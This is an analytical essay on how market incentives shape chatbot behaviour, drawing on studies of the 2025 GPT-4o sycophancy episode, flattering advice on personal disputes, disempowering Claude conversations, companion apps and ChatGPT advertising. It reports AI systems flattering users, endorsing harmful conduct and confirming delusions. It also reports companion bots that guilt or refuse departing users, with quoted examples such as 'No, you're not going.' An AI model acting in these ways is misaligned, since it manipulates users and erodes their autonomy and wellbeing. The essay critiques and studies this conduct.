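GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on April 24, and it had reached all users by the next day.

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything. In a widely shared Reddit post, one user reported that it had described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

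Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. But nobody had asked these testers to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it, even though the company's public guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results from the automated tests and the user trial, and decided to release the update.

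By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on May 2, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The company called this an early assessment and gave no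 figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

After this, OpenAI promised to measure sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model with a bad personality even if users in trials liked it. This bears on the first claim, that competition rewards whatever raises use, because trial users had given OpenAI the kind of signal a market gives, and it was wrong, or at least premature. People may enjoy being told once that their idea is brilliant but grow suspicious when they hear it about every idea. The wider public then corrected the company within days, but they were reacting to flattery that was easy to spot. A model that became slightly more agreeable with every update might never have provoked such complaints.

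### Protests when GPT-4o went away

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company reported that the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to draw out flattery. Many users were furious at the change, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company soon made GPT-5 warmer, saying its tests found no increase in sycophancy. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

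A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable can therefore anger customers, and OpenAI partly gave in to them. These customers may not have been defending flattery, since the version of GPT-4o they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning. A chatbot can also be warm without agreeing with everything, but companies may find it hard to make one less agreeable without making it seem less warm.

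### Agreeable advice about real quarrels

Milder sycophancy was common in other companies' models too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 11,587 questions and statements. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 percent more often than people did. When statements described harmful conduct, such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed the conduct 47 percent of the time. Both figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which the typical model gave to fewer than a third of the prompts.

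The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder reported one case in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

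Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side and another to disagree.

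People who talked to the agreeable chatbot about their own conflict felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined disputes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75 percent of those the chatbot had disagreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those it had agreed with.

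Participants still rated the agreeable answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and those who received them were 13 percent more inclined to ask the same source again. Some called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because the researchers found that people took neutral answers as approval. Part of the gap could therefore come from disagreement making people more apologetic. In the live conversations, some participants may also have been right about their quarrels, in which case approval did not mislead them. This objection doesn't apply to the imagined disputes, where the forum had already found the person at fault.

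The 13 percent is the most important number for the first claim, although it measures whether people intended to return, not whether they did. The results support the second claim less directly, because participants gave their ratings without knowing that the chatbot would have taken their side whatever they had done. Some might have withdrawn their approval if they had known, and an experiment that told them this and asked again would come closer to measuring reflective endorsement.

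### How users rated disempowering conversations

Real conversations offer some evidence of regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examines how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs or their actions do not fit their values. The last two conditions are close to the loss of autonomy in the second claim.

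A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential if Claude confirms a user's delusion or if a user hands over their moral judgment to Claude. The researchers had Claude models sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rate the relevant ones for no, mild, moderate or severe potential. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the totals are rough.

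Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 could have seriously distorted the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Even at the low rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort users' beliefs.

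In the most common pattern, a user proposed a theory, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on it. Some people came to believe that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. Others repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages almost unchanged. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims, since most had asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back.

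Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, but the share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgments or advice. Some who had sent a message Claude wrote said things like "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their intuition. People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception and kept rating their conversations highly.

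The people who said "it wasn't me" are better evidence for the second claim than anything in the research on feeds, because they rejected the influence themselves after seeing what it had led them to do. Clear signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in only about 1 conversation in 5,600, although many people who regret a message would never return to tell Claude. The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Some users may like to defer to an adviser, as people do with doctors, and would still endorse doing so after thinking about it.

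If a company trains on a thumbs-up given when the user first reads a message, it treats the message as good, even though the same user might rate it badly a week later. Asking again later would not help with false beliefs, because the people who held them were still pleased.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model had favored disempowering replies, their share would have risen as it chose from more answers, but the share stayed about the same. Anthropic's training signal therefore seems better than raw user ratings, though it did not discourage replies that users might regret.

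### Whether accuracy also sells

A defender of the market can reply that people pay for chatbots to get correct answers. Praise will not satisfy a programmer whose code crashes, and a flattered entrepreneur who loses money may blame the chatbot. About 40 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's sample concerned software, and under 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. OpenAI's users also complained about the April update without prompting from any regulator.

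The reply is convincing where users can check the answer. A programmer can test code by running it, but a man who decides not to call his sister will never find out how the call would have gone. The disempowerment study fits this distinction, since ratings fell after advice had visibly bad results but stayed high when people did not realize that their new beliefs were false. Competition on accuracy could therefore produce assistants that are excellent at programming but still give poor advice about marriage.

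Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, which seems too strong. OpenAI measured much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and Anthropic says sycophancy has been declining with each generation of Claude. Cheng and colleagues tested models that newer ones have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so their percentages probably overstate the problem in today's best models.

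It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the market. Customers' complaints probably contributed, as did bad publicity and researchers inside the companies who cared about the problem. The companies' figures also come from their own tests, and a model that scores low on prompts written to provoke flattery may still flatter someone in a long conversation about a breakup. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose over the year they studied, even as Anthropic reported less sycophancy. They could not tell whether Claude had changed or people had become more willing to confide in it. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough, because a model can take over someone's decisions without flattering them.

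### What the companies ask of their models

Both companies have written down how they want their models to treat users, and training can draw on these documents as well as on people's ratings. In its new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude does them good and not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude, for example to write code they could not write themselves, but it wants Claude to consider whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is nearly the same as the standard in the second claim.

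OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency, in an update described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also added default behaviors that support human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version broadly similar to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases.

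Someone who asks a chatbot every evening what to text their partner would be a hard case. The Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and this person clearly wants a message written. To protect their agency, a model might ask what they want to tell their partner, but if it asks every evening, they may find it patronizing and switch to a chatbot that just writes the message. Anthropic's standard does not settle the case either. On reflection, a shy person might be grateful for the help, while another might feel that the relationship was no longer their own, and Claude would have to guess which of them it was talking to.

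There is little evidence that models follow their developers' guidelines. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had not tested for it and so released a sycophantic model. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October update and said it was exploring new ways to train them. The Claude conversations in the disempowerment study took place before Anthropic published its constitution, so they can serve as a baseline but do not show whether Claude follows it.

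Outsiders have had little chance to check, because the companies hold the conversation data. Anthropic has run a pilot program in which three outside research institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude, using a tool that protects users' privacy. It hopes to expand the program. If it does, outside researchers could repeat the disempowerment study on newer models and ask users weeks later whether they were still glad they got the advice.

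## Companion chatbots and emotional attachment

People who ask a chatbot for relationship advice sometimes form a relationship with the chatbot. A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build apps for this purpose. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters. Some people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions.

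Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend on the question asked, but trying a companion appears to be much more common than relying on one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults representative of the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Only 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, cite American surveys in which 4 percent of adults use chatbots for companionship and 12 percent of teenagers use them for emotional support or advice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, cite another in which about three quarters of American teenagers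 had used an AI companion at least once.

Companion apps earn money from advertising, in-app purchases and subscriptions, which users are more likely to renew if they can't bear to give up their companion. Sessions on many of these apps last about as long as sessions on games, but the apps lose many of their users in the long run (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). Companies therefore have a strong reason to try to keep users who are about to leave.

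### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in about 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three sets of chat records, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is leaving while the app can still send one more message. In Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas describes this as a moment that companies are tempted to exploit if their income depends on engagement.

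The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app and read the 1,200 replies, counting six kinds of reply as manipulative. GPT-4o wrote the farewells and no person was trying to leave, although the paper calls them "real farewells".

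| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to need the user | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Offering a reason to stay | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
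| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot continues the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

Manipulative replies were most common on PolyBuzz (59 percent) and Talkie (57 percent), followed by Replika (31 percent), Character.AI (26.5 percent) and Chai (13.5 percent). Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. Across the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4 percent) were manipulative. The share was 43 percent in an earlier version of the paper. It may be lower now because the newest version includes only replies that both readers classified the same way. Leaving out Flourish does not explain the drop, because including it would lower the share further, to 31 percent.

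The total also combines very different behavior. The most common tactic was a remark like "You're leaving already?", which is usually polite when a host says it. Refusals to let the user go made up about 5 percent of replies from the five apps. Some of these refusals may have been role-play, since the researchers talked to randomly picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some users may want a character who acts like a possessive boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for such replies or the models learned them in training, so they may be unintentional.

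### Curiosity and anger

The researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to see whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

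All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a friendly farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who read it sent 3.6 messages on average before leaving, compared with 0.23 for those who read the friendly farewell. This comparison produced the paper's headline finding that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because hardly anyone answers an ordinary farewell. The most effective tactic kept people 82 seconds longer, and the others kept them 26 to 47 seconds longer.

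The researchers also asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" message. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after all five tactics, some of which told Jessie off or insisted on leaving. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, confirmed that the "one more thing" message made people more curious without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

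About three quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

This is good evidence that a chatbot can hold people's attention without pleasing them, but weaker evidence about people who are attached to a companion. Participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes, were paid to take part, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

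In another experiment, researchers tested whether these tactics would drive users away. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an invented app and asked how inclined they would be to stop using it, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot begged the user to stay and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm. The "one more thing" message, the most effective tactic, averaged 43, so the experiment detected no increase over the neutral farewell, even though participants rated the message as more manipulative. A company that watched only its customer numbers would have reason to stop the begging but keep using the "one more thing" message.

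However, users may learn to resist. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of the research for a public talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This is close to the definition of autonomy in the second claim, because the influence weakens when people see what it is.

### The one app that let people go

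Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as to making money. The researchers included it as a contrast and predicted that it would not manipulate people who were leaving. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate of manipulation is very likely below 2 percent.

The result shows that a company can build a companion chatbot that lets people leave, but it is much weaker evidence about why the other companies have not. Flourish focuses on mental health, has one companion instead of many characters, and sold no premium features at the time of the study. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could the preferences of the people who built Flourish.

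How the other five apps make money does not simply explain their differences either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies among the five, and Chai had the lowest. The incentive is also not limited to American companies, since Talkie belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax. Following one app before and after a change in how it makes money would be more informative than comparing different apps.

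### A month with a warmer chatbot

The goodbye experiments lasted minutes, but people can keep a companion for years. Kirk and colleagues studied a longer period by having the 2,028 British adults in their survey talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 adults had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a steering vector, to capture the difference between replies that seek a relationship and replies that avoid one. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. Multiplying the vector by a fraction weakens the effect. This method gives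 finer control than written instructions, and users cannot easily override it through conversation.

Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, at five doses from −1 to +1. The warm variants joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and gradually disclosed more about themselves, while the cold ones were formal. The researchers randomly assigned which variant each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

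After the first conversation, people rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm variants and rose for the cold ones by roughly equal amounts. People never found the warm variants more helpful.

Each week the researchers measured separation distress by asking people how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm variants. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all variants, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, people came to feel less understood by the chatbot, especially if it was warm.

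The warm variants did not improve people's emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or their social health (loneliness and connection to others). The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so they may have missed a small benefit rather than been harmed.

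The evidence that a chatbot's warmth adds little to wellbeing is stronger than the evidence that a month of chatbot use does nothing for it. The researchers randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots, but not to the month-long trial or the single-conversation trial.

Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory did not make it more engaging or affect their health. This counts against part of the third claim, which predicts that a system will have more influence over users it remembers. Still, a month of short conversations gives a chatbot much less to remember than years of use would, and the model was much smaller than the best models available at the time.

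Over the month, the warm variants moved people 14 points further than the cold ones from seeing their chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend, though on average people still considered it more of a tool. People also became 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, whereas a single conversation had no effect on that belief.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may crave the next bet long after betting has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues think a mild version of this happened in their trial, because the warm variants lost much of their appeal while separation distress grew. People who had used the warm variants were also 6 points more interested in seeking future AI companionship.

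Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own ratings changed. About 45 percent came to both like and want the chatbot more, while 23 percent came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. However, the 23 percent includes people who talked to cold chatbots about politics. The pattern was only about four percentage points more common with warm variants than with cold ones. It was about nine points more common among people who discussed personal matters with a warm variant than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

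Sadness at the end of a conversation is also a rough measure of wanting, and attachment that outlasts excitement is not a bad sign in itself. Old friends and long-married couples may find each other less thrilling over time and still miss each other more. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that people in a good relationship usually come to feel better understood, whereas participants in their study felt less understood.

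Companies usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, which can mislead them. A company that relied on the first conversation in this trial would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Asking users again after a month would correct most of that error, but even then people slightly preferred the warm variants, which had not measurably improved their health. Counting return visits might be worse, because it measures how much people want to use a chatbot rather than how much they like it.

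People liked a moderate dose of warmth best (+0.5) and found the warmest variant off-putting. Attachment and interest in future companionship also peaked at the moderate dose, so a company that chose the variant people rated highest would also choose the one they became most attached to. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about +0.3, and the researchers found that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

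### Loneliness and human company

Many users say companion chatbots help them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Most said the effect on them was positive overall. They felt understood and more confident, and several were relieved that they no longer had to burden their friends with their problems. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness because people felt heard.

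These reports are compatible with the lack of any improvement in the month-long trial, because a chatbot can cheer someone up every evening without making them any less lonely by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was about 2.5 points better just after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a small benefit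 or harm.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 62 percent of respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing, but only 22 percent of those in the Replika group said they had kept talking to their companion. This counts against the view that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming, though people who seek out a companion may respond differently from people who are assigned one at random.

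Guingrich and Graziano also describe a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Since everyone used the chatbot, these changes might have happened without it. Those who used it longest were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adults who already used companion chatbots on Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute the lower wellbeing mainly to less time with other people.

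The observed link is small. People whose use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

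The direction of causation is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use. Someone who moves to a new city might turn to a chatbot because they see less of their friends. The researchers also lost 63 percent of their sample, mostly because people had left the recruitment platform, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for this. Of those they did reach, 108 people, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI within about a year.

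People may feel cared for by a chatbot without being less lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed survey answers from 467 people who used AI socially, three quarters of whom named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Users with deeper companionship felt more cared for and connected, but their loneliness differed only slightly from other users'. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether the chatbots changed anyone's loneliness.

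### Users who want to stop

A companion chatbot can affect a person's wellbeing and autonomy differently. Someone might be happier with a companion they feel unable to give up, or might freely choose one that does them no good. The trials mainly measured wellbeing, so they provide little evidence about whether people endorse their attachment on reflection.

Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were clearly unwilling users, in Frankfurt's terms. A woman who had tried to stop talking to her AI boyfriend on Maoxiang, a Chinese app, said it "feels like taking drugs". A man who hid his relationship from his friends said, "I just cannot stop using it." Seven of the 16 interviewees broke up with their companions, and five of them later went back, often because they were lonely.

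Even here, reflection is hard to separate from social pressure. The man who could not stop had artist friends who were strongly against AI, and another participant felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. Some of these users might have been content with their companions if nobody had made fun of them. Others did not struggle to stop. One man lost interest when his exams ended, and a woman deleted her app about two months after a breakup because she no longer needed the distraction. The study had sixteen participants, recruited largely through online communities, so it cannot show which experience is typical.

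Nguyen and colleagues looked for similar signs in chat records donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They distinguish reliance on a chatbot for emotional support, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces the user's autonomy. They excluded conversations that were purely role-play. Of the rest, 63 percent contained at least one behavior related to overreliance, and 10.5 percent contained evidence of harm.

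The 63 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because some of these "conversations" were chat histories with thousands of messages, and a single sign was enough for a history to count. Fewer than 10 percent of users' messages contained such a sign. The gap between the two figures is more informative, because it suggests that people often depend on a chatbot in ways that might limit their autonomy without visible harm. A company or regulator that looked only for harm would miss most of these cases.

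The trials cannot rule out serious harm concentrated among a few vulnerable people. Guingrich and Graziano found no larger social effects among more vulnerable participants, but the Replika group included only 31 of them. Even in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a harm that struck one person in a thousand would have affected about two participants. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants for safety, which a commercial app may not do. None of these studies included minors, although many teenagers use companions and some families have sued companies over the deaths of young users.

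Attachment to a companion chatbot does not always keep a user with the company that made it. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people who already had companions talked once a week to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. By the third week, they had begun to see it in much the same way as their own companion. If attachment transfers this easily, a user who dislikes how one company treats them could move to another, though they might still have the same need for a chatbot's companionship.

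## Advertising in AI chatbots

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and every answer costs OpenAI money. In February 2026, the company began to cover some of that cost with advertisements. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there. A chatbot company with advertisers can earn more when people stay longer, as a social media company can, but unlike most social media companies it also advises people on what to buy.

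### How ads reached ChatGPT

OpenAI set out its rules for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. At first, only logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or on Go, which costs $8 a month, would see ads. More expensive plans would have none. Labeled ads would appear at the bottom of answers when a product or service was relevant to the conversation, but not near topics such as health, mental health or politics. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

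Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they are moving to a smaller apartment and asks how to fit in a home office. A language model infers what they want from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes". It considers the conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about when to show the ad. If the user has personalization on, it also considers some of their other ChatGPT activity.

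An ad for a folding desk might win the auction. If the person buys the desk, the shop can report the sale to OpenAI, and that report helps the system choose later ads. The Keyword reports that OpenAI also sends some user identifiers to its advertising partners, although OpenAI says it does not send them conversations.

OpenAI has since loosened several of the original limits. Ads are now available in 89 countries. In August the company allowed some health and finance ads, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counted four changes to the advertising rules since March. In October OpenAI confirmed a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on an answer, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026).

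OpenAI's promise about sensitive topics also seems to cover less than many people would assume. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found ads on about 29 percent of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with under 3 percent in Google's AI Mode. The ChatGPT figure does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because SE Ranking sells software to search marketers and its healthcare prompts may include harmless ones about electric toothbrushes.

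### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google puts ads in AI Mode (its conversational search) and in AI Overviews (the generated answers that appear with ordinary search results). Its Gemini chatbot had no ads in March 2026, but Search Engine Land reported that Google had not ruled them out.

Meta can profit from a conversation without putting an ad in it. Since December 2025, it has used what people discuss with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may see an ad for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and political views for this purpose. Because the ad appears later and in another app, the user may never connect it with the conversation.

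Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can ask about stress or habits, whereas one with advertisers also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that ads kept apart from the answers would still encourage a company to prolong conversations, even though the most useful conversation might be short. It did not rule out changing the policy and said it would explain any change.

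These reasons are sensible, but they also suit Anthropic's business, which depends mainly on companies and subscribers. Anthropic even made fun of chatbot advertising in a Super Bowl campaign, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT, sparking industry backlash*. Even without ads in Claude, its users' data can be used for advertising. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), cites research that found Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants sharing consumer data directly with companies like Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

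### What a heavy user is worth

The effect of advertising on a company's incentives can be shown with a simple sum. Suppose that a company spends a tenth of a cent on answering each message and earns a fifth of a cent per message from ads. A light user sends 100 messages a month and a heavy user sends 1,000. With these invented numbers, the company's monthly profit from each user would be:

| Plan | Light user | Heavy user |
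|---|---|---|
| Free, with ads | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| $20 subscription, no ads | $19.90 | $19.00 |
| $8 subscription, no ads | $7.90 | $7.00 |
| $8 subscription, with ads | $8.10 | $9.00 |

On the free plan, the heavy user is worth ten times as much as the light one, but on a subscription without ads, the heavy user pays the same and costs more to serve. Adding ads to the $8 plan, as OpenAI did with Go, gives the company a reason to prefer the heavy subscriber. This assumes that ads earn more per message than an answer costs. If they earn less, the company loses money on every extra message from a free user.

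The average revenue per message also combines questions that can earn money, such as one about mattresses, with questions that probably earn nothing, such as one about Roman history. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2 percent of ChatGPT conversations. An ad-funded company may therefore gain more by turning a conversation toward a purchase than by making it longer. OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimize for time spent and still have this incentive. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns already pay per click or bid for outcomes such as sales.

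So far ads earn OpenAI very little per person. EconoTimes reported in *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) that Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said in early December that ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The higher figure is a shopping peak projected over a full year, so the lower one is a better guide. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion is about $1.70 each per year. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, as much as ads bring in from nearly sixty average users.

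Advertisers may also be paying too much. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who expects the same return as on Google. One known account paid $1.72. If advertisers conclude the same, OpenAI will have to lower its prices or make the ads more effective. It has said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. A native ad usually resembles the material around it, though OpenAI may only mean letting people chat with a shop.

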